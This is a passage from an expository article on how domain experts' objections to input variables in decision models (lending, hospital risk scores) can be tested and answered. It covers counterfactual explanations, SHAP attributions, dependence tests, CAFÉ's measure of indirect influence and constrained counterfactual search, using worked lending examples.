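# Expert Objections to Variables in Decision Models: Revising Explanations, Models and Oversight

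## Decision models, their explanations and expert objections

An expert objection to a variable is a domain expert's judgement that a statistical model used to make decisions about people should not use one of its inputs, called the disputed variable. The domain expert knows the field and may be a doctor, a loan officer or a caseworker, but need not know any machine learning. Banks, hospitals, insurers and public bodies use such models for tasks such as granting or refusing loans, ranking patients by risk and setting premiums. A deployed decision model is a trained model whose outputs already determine or inform decisions in real cases. The decision subject is the person the decision is about.

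Experts usually discover a variable they dispute through an explanation of a particular decision, and the obvious response is to change the explanation. That may be the right response, but leaving the variable out of the explanation is easily mistaken for removing it from the model, which would still use it to make decisions.

A model's prediction is also distinct from the decision based on it. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that a credit model predicts whether someone will default, while the lender's system decides whether to lend, and may well lend to a risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. The decision usually depends on whether the prediction crosses a threshold, so an input can change the prediction a lot without changing the decision.

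### A lending example

Suppose that a lender gives every applicant a score and approves those who reach 10:

score = 2 × income (in units of €10,000) + years in the job − 3 if the applicant lives in a certain district

One applicant lives in the district, earns €40,000 and has been in the job for three years. The score is 8 + 3 − 3 = 8, and the lender refuses the application. A credit expert reviews the case and objects to the district variable.

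The lender is invented, but real lenders have used similar rules. The student-loan company Earnest once scored refinancing applicants using variables and weights that people had chosen by hand, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement filed in court. One variable was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college.

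### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing how the model works. For the applicant who scored 8, any one of three changes would have been enough: an income of €50,000 (score 10), five years in the job (10), or an address outside the district (11).

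To choose among them, a program looks for the nearest input that yields the other decision:

c = arg min d(x, x′), over all x′ with f(x′) ≥ t

Here x is the applicant's actual inputs, x′ is any altered version of them, and f(x′) is the model's score for that version. The threshold, t, is 10 in the example. The function d measures the distance between x and x′. "Arg min" means that the search returns the x′ with the smallest distance from x, and this x′ is the counterfactual, c.

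Wachter and colleagues reach much the same point by a slightly different method. They minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the desired score and λ sets the penalty for missing it, and they repeat the search with increasing values of λ until the score is close enough to y′. The search changes only the inputs and keeps the model fixed.

Most of the judgement lies in d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (the median gap between people's values and the middle value) and adding up the results:

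d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A change then counts for little if the input varies widely across the population. Adding absolute changes rather than squared ones also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. Suppose the deviation is €10,000 for income and four years for time in the job. An extra €10,000 counts as 1 and two extra years count as 0.5, so the applicant receives the explanation based on time in the job.

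The district is harder to handle because it is a yes-or-no input. The median absolute deviation of such an input is zero whenever one answer is more common than the other, so the formula would divide by zero, and someone has to set the weight of a change of address by hand. The explanation cites the district if that weight is 0.3 but omits it if the weight is 3, even though in both cases the applicant's score is 8 and the district has lowered it by three points.

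Designers now ask for more from a counterfactual than closeness to the original case. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists desirable properties, including that a counterfactual should change few inputs, change only what the person can change, and describe a profile that resembles real cases. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) builds one of these properties into the search by keeping protected traits fixed.

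A counterfactual can therefore show that a prediction depends on a disputed variable, but it cannot show that the prediction doesn't. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score, using data on which such models are known to disadvantage Black students. They then asked what changes would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. For the two Black students, both the exam score and race had to change. For the three white students, only the exam score did. The network took race as an input for all five, but someone who read only the white students' explanations would have seen no sign of it.

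Readers also infer more from a counterfactual explanation than it states. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old who is advised by a bank to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, and so assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34. It may not if the model is complicated, and the explanation includes no warning of this.

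### Feature attributions

A feature attribution lists how much each input contributed to the model's output. Refused borrowers in the United States are most likely to see this form of explanation, because US law requires lenders to state their principal reasons. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which the lender computes an importance score for every input and copies the highest-scoring inputs into the refusal letter.

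Two methods dominate. LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one near the case in question and reads the shares off the simple model. SHAP borrows from the theory of cooperative games. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the person's real inputs one at a time, and records how far the output moves at each step. Since the order of revealing can matter, it averages each input's effect over all orders, or over a sample of them. The shares then add up exactly:

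f(x) = average output + Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_d

where Φ₁ is the share of the first input, and so on through all d of them.

The lending rule is easy to calculate with because it is additive, meaning that each input contributes its own term regardless of the others. Günther and colleagues note that in such a model an input's SHAP share is its term minus the average of that term. Suppose the average applicant earns €45,000 and has five years in the job, and a fifth of applicants live in the district. The average score is then 13.4. The refused applicant's shares are −1 for income, −2 for years in the job and −2.4 for the district, which together bring the score down from 13.4 to 8.

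The district comes first in this list, but the counterfactual search, which heavily penalized moving house, returned time in the job and left the district out. Both explanations are correct, but only the list would have prompted the expert to object.

Attributions also have a gap, because they divide up the score rather than explain the decision. A second applicant from the district, with €30,000 and one year in the job, scores 4, and the district's share is again −2.4. Without the district term, this applicant would score 7, and the lender would still refuse.

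Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a more clear-cut example with three yes-or-no inputs and a threshold of 1. The score is 22, and the inputs' SHAP shares are 6, 6 and 10. The third input has the largest share but never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only when one of the other two is present, and either of those is enough to reach the threshold alone. Computing the shares for the decision instead of the score corrects this by giving the third input a share of zero. But two different rules then produce the same shares of one half, one half and zero, even though under one rule a person must change both of the first two inputs to alter the decision, while under the other changing either is enough.

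Outside additive models, the shares can mislead even about how a variable affects the score. In a heart-disease model that Günther and colleagues examined, the share for age rose with age among similar patients. But when they increased one patient's age and held everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. A doctor who relied on the shares to object that the model raised risk with age would have been wrong about that patient.

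### Grounds of objection

People who build models routinely encounter objections of this kind. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, interviewed seven data scientists in finance, health care and media, all of whom had found patterns in their models that conflicted with what they knew of the field. One, in health care, had removed inputs after talking to domain experts. At another's firm, in finance, a legal compliance team inspected the model and decided which inputs could stay. The reasons for objecting varied, as they do among experts generally.

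A variable in a decision model may be unlawful. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit because of his age, sex, first language and rural address. He would have met the company's criteria if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. This counterfactual explanation of the refusal is also the basis of the complaint. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2020), later reminded all banks that the equality tribunal had found the use of gender prohibited without exceptions, while age might be acceptable, mainly for young applicants. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) found that some lenders had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful under equality legislation.

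An expert may instead call a variable unfair without disputing the statistics. Wang and colleagues showed their seven participants a loan model that gave lower scores to people with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people have little experience of repaying. One of the five raised the scores anyway, explaining, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another of the five would not change them without consulting finance experts. More data would not have settled that disagreement. The credit expert's objection to the district may be similar. The expert may accept that residents default more often, but think it wrong to penalise this applicant for the neighbours' defaults.

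A data artefact is a real pattern in the records that comes from how the records arose. The standard example is a model that predicts a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) explains that hospitals were more likely to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would withhold the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. Working with a physician, Wang and colleagues removed the effect of asthma from such a model, so that it treats asthmatic patients as being at average risk. They call the edit conservative because the true risk may be above average. The 2023 paper argues that adjusting the weight on asthma does not fix the underlying problem, which is that the model predicts who survives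 with hospital care when doctors want to know who would survive without it. That diagnosis seems right, though a hospital already using the model might reasonably want the edit in the meantime.

Some variables exist only after the event they are supposed to predict. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital from billing codes alone, using the records of 180,640 patients. The best model scored 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Staff finalise such codes only after the patient has left the hospital or died, a problem that a ward doctor would spot at once from a list of the inputs. Of 92 published studies that predicted something about a hospital stay from data on the same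 stay, 37 used such codes.

Finally, the person may be unable to change the variable. In discussing insurance pricing, *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) describes advice to alter a fixed characteristic as asking policyholders to change who they are rather than what they do. Cheon and colleagues show a refused borrower for whom the four inputs with the highest SHAP scores either could not change, such as age, or would not have altered the outcome however they changed. Changes to two other inputs, monthly income and the holding of several credit lines, could have altered it.

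The weight of this last ground depends on the purpose of the explanation. Wachter and colleagues distinguish between helping people understand a decision, helping them contest it, and helping them get a better one next time. Age is useless for getting a better decision next time, but it may be the most valuable item on the list when someone wants to contest a decision.

### What an objection asks for

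"The model should not use the district" sounds like a single demand, but the person making it may want any of three things.

The expert may want a different explanation of the same decision. In that case, the lender tells the applicant that an income of €50,000 would have been enough, and does not mention the district. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a way to do this, using the example of a man with a high predicted risk of heart attack. If the program assigns an infinite cost to changing gender, it will search for explanations in daily habits instead, however strongly gender affects the score. This remedy changes only the search for explanations, so the applicant still scores 8 and the lender still refuses.

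The expert may instead want a different decision in this case. The remedy is an override, in which a human reviewer replaces the model's decision and grants the loan. An override doesn't change the model, so the next applicant from the district still loses three points.

The remaining possibility is to change the model. If the lender removes the district term and leaves the rest alone, the applicant scores 11 and gets the loan. Every other resident of the district whose old score was at least 7 but below 10 also gets a loan. The district may still influence decisions, because other inputs can carry information about where people live.

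The reason for an objection often indicates which remedy could answer it. If the objection is that the applicant cannot act on a variable, a better explanation may be enough. If the variable is unlawful, changing only the explanation makes matters worse, because it removes evidence of the breach without correcting it. If a model used at admission relies on a billing code that is assigned only after the patient goes home, a different model is needed, because the code is not available at admission.

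All three remedies appear in the Earnest case, and none substituted for another. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that staff chose reasons for refusals from a menu that lacked some of the education variables the models used, so they picked some other reason. Until 2018 underwriters could in practice override the model, with no written policy on when to do so, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances received different outcomes. The refinancing scorecard included the college default rate until September 2017, and the Attorney General alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied the allegations. In the settlement, the company agreed to pay $2.5 million and stop using the variable (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

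## Testing whether a decision depends on the disputed variable

Every remedy relies on the expert being right that the decision depends on the disputed variable, so this is worth checking first. The simplest test is to change that variable, keep every other input the same, and run the model again. For the refused applicant, changing the address to one outside the district raises the score from 8 to 11, which is enough for the loan, so the refusal depended on the district.

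For another resident, who earns €20,000 and has been in the job for three years, the same change raises the score from 4 to 7, and the lender refuses either way. The model uses the district in both cases, but only the first decision depends on it. Approvals can depend on it too. An applicant who lives elsewhere and scores 11 would score 8 in the district and be refused. That applicant has no reason to complain, so a lender that tests only the decisions people complain about will miss such cases.

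Anyone who can run the model can run this test, but they must choose which values to try. The district has only one alternative, but age has dozens, and a decision that is the same at 40 and 45 may be different at 60. A single reversal proves that the decision depends on the variable. If the decision stays the same, the test rules out dependence only for the values tried.

### Model use and the dependence of one decision

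*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives exact definitions of bias for models with yes-or-no inputs. It calls a decision biased if changing only protected inputs, meaning those the decision should not use, can reverse that decision. A model is biased if it can make at least one biased decision.

Both kinds of bias can be identified from what the paper calls sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were removed. A decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons includes a protected input. A model is biased if at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that includes a protected input.

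The paper's example is a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected attributes. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her grades and exam result are enough to admit her, so her admission doesn't depend on her hometown. But her grades and hometown would also have been enough, which proves that the model is biased. Of two women with good grades who failed the exam, it would admit only the one from a rich hometown. Changing Lisa's hometown and rerunning the model would not have revealed this bias, because she would still have been admitted.

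Bob's case shows another weakness of the simple test. He has good grades, failed the exam, and comes from a rich hometown. If the tester changes only his sex, the college still admits him because of his hometown. If the tester changes only his hometown, the college still admits him because he is male. If the tester changes both, the college rejects him. Testing one variable at a time would find that neither variable mattered, although his admission depended on the pair.

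Listing every sufficient reason avoids these mistakes, but the paper's method needs the complete decision rule as a logical circuit. People who can only run the model have to test combinations of changes instead.

### Grounds for contesting a decision

Once a test shows that a decision depended on the disputed variable, the decision subject may want to use the result to contest the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask when a counterfactual gives someone a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They require only enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision, so the person has to show a serious possibility of error.

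Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, whom an employer has rejected. One more year of experience would have got him the job, and this is the smallest such change by the program's measure of distance. He would also have got the job if he had been white. Huang and Grote argue that he may rely on this second counterfactual even though it isn't the smallest change, because any measure of distance is open to dispute. In the lending example, the weight someone chose for a change of address determined whether the explanation mentioned the district, and it would be odd if that choice also determined whether the applicant could complain about the district.

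Their general rule requires that the altered variable be inadmissible under the relevant legal, institutional or moral standards, and that the decision depend on it robustly enough to justify a review. They don't specify how robust the dependence must be. A score that moves from 8 to 11 seems a much stronger case than one that moves from 9.9 to 10 on the basis of an estimated income.

Sometimes the counterfactual is only part of the case. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after employers used a personality test. He would need to show that a better test result would have got him an interview, that his illness caused the poor result, and that it did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another candidate with the same counterfactual might have no such evidence.

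The number of tests is a practical obstacle. Huang and Grote describe a candidate who would still have been rejected if only their race had been changed to white or only their gender to male, but would have got an interview if both had been changed. As with Bob, only the combined change reveals the problem. With n suspect yes-or-no variables, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to try, or 3 for two variables, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Each test takes little computation, but an organisation can't practically include a thousand counterfactuals in a refusal letter.

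Someone therefore has to choose which variations to disclose. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the right to an explanation of such a decision exists mainly to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. It added that a national court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far a variation in the person's data would have changed the result. The judgment doesn't settle who picks the variation. A company that picks it can mention income and leave out the district, which is the kind of selective disclosure Huang and Grote warn about.

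Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects put their own questions to the model. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better personality score, and then with a different race. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows the details of his or her own life but not which of them matter. They suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and domain knowledge could help people choose their questions, and they accept that this would make counterfactual explanations cost much more than their advocates have supposed.

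A domain expert inside the organisation, such as a lender's credit expert, is better placed than an applicant to test the decision, because the lender can allow as many tests as it likes and the expert already has a suspicion to test. It makes sense to run the combinations at that stage and keep the results, so that an applicant who complains later doesn't have to rediscover them with a handful of questions.

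### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) are more sceptical. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, they apply a stricter standard by asking what would justify overturning a decision. They argue that common explanation methods rarely provide such a justification, even when an explanation exposes something absurd in the model.

In one example, a model trained on German credit records refuses an applicant who wants to borrow 1,344 but would accept the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for 38 more doesn't make the applicant a better credit risk, so the model must be wrong about at least one of the two loans. But the error may be in accepting the larger loan, so the inconsistency alone doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

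Freiesleben and colleagues also construct an example in which the original decision is certainly correct and the error lies in the counterfactual. Suppose that each person's true chance of repaying is x, and that a lender should approve anyone whose chance is above 0.5. The model instead estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. Someone with x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is correctly refused. A counterfactual search finds that this person would have been approved at x = 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52, but that approval would have been a mistake because the true chance is still below 0.5. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision in similar cases. With each method, an explanation that conflicts with sound human intuition shows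 only that the model makes an error somewhere near the case being explained.

The logic is sound, but the credit example is weak evidence of how often such absurdities arise, because the applicant was chosen for having the closest counterfactual of all those refused. The model was also a decision tree that was right 68% of the time on data in which 70% of borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right slightly more often.

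They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

- The model used incorrect data about the person, and the correct data would have led to a different decision.
- Facts that the model did not consider would change the assessment.
- Other models, which the developers had equally good reason to choose, disagree about the person. If 30% of them would approve an applicant and 70% would refuse, then whichever decision is right, at least 30% of the models get it wrong.

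This applies to some expert objections more than others. Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own standard: whether the true probability of repayment, given the inputs, is above the threshold. If people in the district do default more often, refusing the applicant may meet that standard, but the credit expert who calls the refusal unfair is disputing the standard itself. The paper does not analyze ethical objections or protected attributes, so it gives no reason to dismiss the expert's objection.

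When a rule forbids the variable, the single-variable test is also much better evidence than the paper's examples suggest. Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man who would have met its criteria if he had been a woman. That was evidence about his own refusal, and he did not have to prove that he would have repaid the loan. This doesn't necessarily mean he should have got the credit, because a model built without the forbidden variables might have refused him for other reasons. The natural response is to make the decision again without those variables.

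The sceptical argument is stronger for objections about accuracy, but its standard of correctness is incomplete. The model that gives pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death is correct by the paper's definition, because the hospital records show fewer deaths among them. Other models trained on the same records would probably make similar predictions, and the patient's data may be accurate. The doctor needs the second kind of evidence, a fact the model did not use, such as the hospital's plan to send this patient home.

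The two papers differ less in practice than their conclusions suggest. A nearby error may be enough to start a review even if it can't determine the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend letting people run the model on a limited set of altered inputs, which is close to what Huang and Grote propose.

### Variables with no link to the outcome

Even a correct test result can lead an expert to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a model predicts infection from a skin-temperature sensor that also picks up the warmth of the room. A second input records the room temperature, which has nothing to do with infection, but subtracting it makes the sensor reading more accurate, so a good model will use it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

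Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study the simplest version:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here z is the outcome, which is either −1 or 1, and η is noise. The first input contains the outcome plus noise. The second contains only the noise, so on its own it predicts the outcome no better than chance. Together they predict the outcome perfectly, because x₁ − x₂ = z.

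Suppose z = −1 and η = 2, so that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The model's score is −1, and the decision changes at zero. The nearest point where the score is zero, by straight-line distance, is x₁ = x₂ = 1.5. Half of the change is therefore to x₂, the suppressor, which has no connection to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues show that the nearest counterfactual changes the suppressor whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated. SHAP and LIME also attribute importance to the suppressor, and in some cases the model's weight on it is more than twice the weight on the informative input.

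A doctor who learns that a cooler room would have changed the prediction may well object that room temperature does not cause infections. The objection is medically correct, and the single-variable test will confirm that the model uses room temperature, but removing the variable would make the predictions worse.

The way to tell is to look at the data as well as the model and check whether the variable alone is associated with the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that several proposed remedies for misleading attributions effectively do this by fitting each input to the outcome separately. The check also distinguishes suppressors from confounded inputs, which *Feature salience* (2026) describes as sharing a hidden cause with the outcome. A confounded input is associated with the outcome, though that association may disappear when the model moves to a new setting.

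The check isn't conclusive. The analysis by Wilming and colleagues covers a linear problem with two inputs, and they expect real suppressors to have some association with the outcome. A variable may also matter only in combination with another. When the association is weak or absent, the expert should ask what the variable might be correcting for before demanding its removal. That question matters less if the objection is legal, because where the law forbids a variable without exception, showing that the model uses it only as a correction is unlikely to help the lender.

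### Influence through other inputs

The single-variable test can also miss a real problem. If the lender deletes the district from its model, changing the district can no longer change the score, so the test will never show an effect. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025, revised 2026) describes a model that predicts default from income, credit score, precise location and commute distance. The company removes location to comply with a new policy, but it calculates commute distance from the applicant's home and workplace. When an applicant moves house, the commute changes, and so does the predicted risk.

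Direct influence is the change in output when the disputed variable changes and every other input stays fixed. Total influence also includes the effect of any inputs that change as a result:

direct influence: τ_direct(x) = M(x with Z = θ₁, other inputs fixed) − M(x with Z = θ₀, other inputs fixed)

total influence: τ_total(x) = M(x with Z = θ₁, affected inputs updated) − M(x with Z = θ₀, affected inputs updated)

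M is the model's output, x is one person's inputs, Z is the disputed variable, and θ₀ and θ₁ are the two values of Z to compare. The single-variable test measures Z's direct influence on the output. CAFÉ measures both this and Z's indirect influence through other inputs, using only the model's predictions, a set of past records and a list of which inputs affect which.

In the lending example, suppose the lender replaces the three-point penalty for the district with a deduction of one point for every 10 km of commuting. The refused applicant still lives in the district and commutes 30 km, so the score remains 8 + 3 − 3 = 8.

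The tester first declares which inputs the district affects, in this case the commute but not income or years in the job. The tester then chooses the values to compare, here living in the district and living outside it. For a variable such as age, CAFÉ compares the 10th and 90th percentiles by default.

Next, CAFÉ changes the applicant's district and estimates how the commute would change as a result, based on how the commute varies with the district in past records. Suppose that residents commute 25 km on average and other people 5 km. This applicant travels 5 km further than the average resident, so CAFÉ adds 5 km to the average for people outside the district and estimates a commute of 10 km. If the district affected several inputs, CAFÉ would update them in causal order, using the updated values of earlier inputs to estimate later ones.

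Finally, it compares the outputs. The model gives 8 for the version with a 30 km commute and 10 for the version with a 10 km commute. The district's direct influence is zero because it is no longer an input. Its total influence is 2 points, enough to reverse the refusal.

To judge the model as a whole, CAFÉ averages the size of the total influence over n people:

I(M) = (1/n) Σ |τ_total(x)|

The absolute values stop gains for some people from cancelling out losses for others. The model passes if I(M) is no higher than a tolerance, δ, which the organisation or its regulator must set. A high average shows that the variable influences the model's outputs. To find out whether one person's decision depends on it, the tester must also check whether that person's two outputs fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

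CAFÉ can also measure the influence along a single path, such as the one through commute distance. It updates only the inputs on that path and subtracts the direct influence from the result. The lender can then see which input to examine if the model fails.

### How well CAFÉ works

Mazhar and Galhotra first tested CAFÉ on two standard artificial networks, one about car insurance and the other about monitoring hospital patients. The rules that generate the data are known, so they could calculate each variable's true influence. For each run, they generated 1,200 cases. They used 960 to train the model and learn how the inputs affect one another, and 240 for testing. They then tried to remove one variable's influence by four methods, including retraining without that variable.

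The main measure was how often a test correctly ranked two variables by influence, where guessing would score 0.5. CAFÉ scored 0.92 on the insurance network and 0.93 on the hospital network. None of the existing checks, which included SHAP, scored above 0.71.

The reason is clearest in the models retrained without the variable. On average, 84% of its influence survived in the insurance network and 93% in the hospital network, because other inputs carried it. SHAP and three other checks of direct influence gave exactly zero for all of these models. CAFÉ detected the remaining influence in every one, and raised no false alarms on models that used neither the variable nor anything it affected. The lack of false alarms is guaranteed when the list of causes is correct, because the inputs such a model uses are then the same in both versions of each case. The ranking scores are a more demanding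 test.

The authors also trained models to predict income from 24,129 census records, then retrained them without a chosen variable. Using CAFÉ, they estimated that 32% of education's influence remained after they removed education, and 27% after they removed occupation as well. When they removed sex, 94% of its influence remained through a column that records whether someone is a husband or a wife. Most people would not call a model blind to sex if it still has that column. These percentages are estimates because nobody knows the true causal structure of the census data.

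Even when CAFÉ measures a variable's influence correctly, an overall figure can hide how much the model relies on that variable. In one constructed case, two paths had influences of +0.53 and −0.50, so the total was small despite the model's heavy reliance on the variable. In another, the average influence was 0.076, but it was 0.39 for a group that made up a tenth of the population. An expert who objects on behalf of a particular group should ask for that group's figure.

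### The declared causal graph

CAFÉ needs the user to supply a causal graph, which shows which inputs affect which. It does not test any path the graph leaves out. Including a path that doesn't exist is usually safer than omitting a real one, because it produces false alarms that someone can investigate. In tests, adding one false link to an input that the clean models used caused CAFÉ to wrongly flag 93% of those models in the insurance network and 80% in the hospital network.

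The graph does not need to be detailed. The one for the census data only put the variables into five groups in causal order, from demographics to working hours and capital, with every variable allowed to affect all the later ones. Even after a fifth of the links were randomly deleted, CAFÉ still flagged every model that retained some influence. Some links need no guesswork because the organisation's own software calculates one input from another, as with commute distance.

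Other links are matters of judgement, and the result may depend on them. In the location example, Mazhar and Galhotra hold income fixed because they assume that location and income are related only through a common cause. Under that assumption, CAFÉ does not count any information about location that income carries. The credit expert may want it counted. If the district's residents earn less because of how the city developed, income is still a proxy for the district (a permitted input that carries information about the disputed variable). A finding of no influence would not answer an objection to the use of this proxy. The expert should therefore help to draw the graph, or at least see it before accepting the result.

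Mazhar and Galhotra designed CAFÉ to check whether a removal had worked, but the calculation doesn't require one. The lender can run it when the expert first objects, to find out how much the district matters and through which inputs, and again after changing the model. The lender needs the first result as a baseline to measure how much of the influence the change removed. In the paper's experiments, a test took less than a second on a laptop once CAFÉ had learned how the inputs were related, so the lender could repeat the test after every model update.

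## Explaining the same decision without the disputed variable

Suppose the test confirms that the refusal depended on the district, and the credit expert asks for an explanation that leaves the district out. For a counterfactual, this takes one extra condition in the search:

c = arg min d(x, x′), over all x′ with f(x′) ≥ t and x′_Z = x_Z

The new condition keeps the disputed variable, Z, at the applicant's actual value. The model, f, is unchanged. The applicant still loses three points for living in the district, so income and time in the job must together contribute 13 points, up from the current 11. Either an income of €50,000 or five years in the job would be enough.

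Both statements are true, but the applicant's 11 points would already be enough for the loan anywhere outside the district. The extra income or the extra two years therefore only make up for a penalty that the explanation omits. Other refused residents are also told to gain up to three points more than they would need elsewhere, which is equivalent to €15,000 of income or three years in the job.

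Only computing the decision without the district would remove the penalty. Whether the lender must disclose it is a separate question.

### Ways of constraining the search

The simplest constraint is to lock an input so that it can't change. *DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) describes an interactive tool that lets users lock any input or limit its range. Like many counterfactual programs, the tool uses gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the inputs in the direction that most improves the result. It keeps a locked input fixed by setting its gradient to zero. If an input has a permitted range, the tool lets the value drift and moves it back inside the range every few steps.

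A range limit on a yes-or-no variable such as the district has the same effect as a lock. It is more useful for age. An applicant can't become younger but can wait a year, so the lender might allow age to rise by at most one or two years.

Setting a high penalty for changing a variable is a weaker constraint than locking it. Suppose the lender gives a change of address a penalty of 0.8. Two more years in the job have a penalty of 0.5 on the scale used earlier, so the explanation cites the job and omits the district. If the applicant's contract is about to end and the program locks time in the job, the lowest remaining penalty for a change to income is 1, so the explanation cites the district again. Only an infinite penalty, which amounts to a lock, rules this out.

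### Rejecting steps that break an expert's rules

Locks apply to one input at a time, so the search can still return impossible combinations. *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (Afrabandpey and Spranger, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who must go from less than a year in a job to at least four years without getting older. The paper's method lets a domain expert rule out such results.

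It builds on DiCE, a widely used program that generates several different counterfactuals at once by minimising

(1/K) Σ loss(f(cₖ), y′) + (λ₁/K) Σ d(cₖ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, c_K)

K is the number of counterfactuals. The first term penalises counterfactuals that fail to produce the desired decision, y′, and the second penalises distance from the person's real inputs. The last term rewards differences among the counterfactuals. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

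The expert can add two types of rule. One fixes a direction, for example that age can only rise. The other links a cause to an effect, for example that more education means a higher age. At each step of the search, the program checks every linked pair:

v = sign(gᵢ) − sign(gⱼ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for the cause (education) and gⱼ is the gradient for the effect (age). If v is 0, the two are moving in the same direction and the program keeps the step. If v is 2 or −2, they are moving in opposite directions, so the program sets gᵢ to zero, which leaves education unchanged for that step while other inputs continue to move. If v is 1 or −1, only one of the two is moving. The program rejects a change in education without a change in age, but it allows age to rise alone, since people get older even if they don't gain more education.

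The rules are easy to supply because the expert doesn't have to say how much one input changes another. But the program checks only the direction of each change, so a counterfactual in which someone gains a doctorate and ages by only a month would pass.

An expert could use the same rules to keep a disputed variable out of the explanation by declaring that it may neither rise nor fall. Afrabandpey and Spranger didn't try this. Their rules covered only age, education and employment. One of their two datasets also included race and gender, and the search could suggest changing either. The rules came from four data scientists who knew the datasets, not from people who worked in lending or employment.

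They tested the method on people in two small studies. In the first, 18 participants each looked at five cases from census records. For each case they ranked ten counterfactuals, five from ordinary DiCE and five from the version with rules, without knowing which were which. All 18 gave the version with rules a better average rank. The top-ranked counterfactual came from that version 64.4% of the time.

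The second study, with 16 participants and German credit records, tested whether adding personal preferences to the expert rules improved the counterfactuals further. Participants rated how hard each input would be to change, from 1 to 5, and the program multiplied the penalty for changing that input by the rating. Ten of the 16 gave these counterfactuals a better average rank than those based on the expert rules alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were also judging other people's loan applications, so they had little reason to care which changes were hard.

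The first result, that people prefer suggestions someone could follow, is convincing. But nobody told the participants that an explanation might omit something the model had used, so the studies can't show how people would feel about such an omission.

### Searching within a user's limits

In *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo have the user list the inputs that may change and give a range for each. A second list, drawn from domain knowledge, contains protected inputs that the program must not change.

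Suppose the refused applicant would accept suggestions of an income of up to €60,000 and up to seven years in the job, and the lender protects the district variable. UFCE first finds approved applicants who resemble this one and trims the ranges to values found among them. If the highest earner among them made €55,000, the income range would stop there. In this example, their incomes run from below €40,000 to above €60,000, so the income range doesn't change.

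The program then tries changing a single input, starting in the middle of its range. An income of €50,000 gives a score of 10, which is enough, so it looks for a smaller rise that also works and finds none. If the midpoint had failed, it would have searched the upper half of the range.

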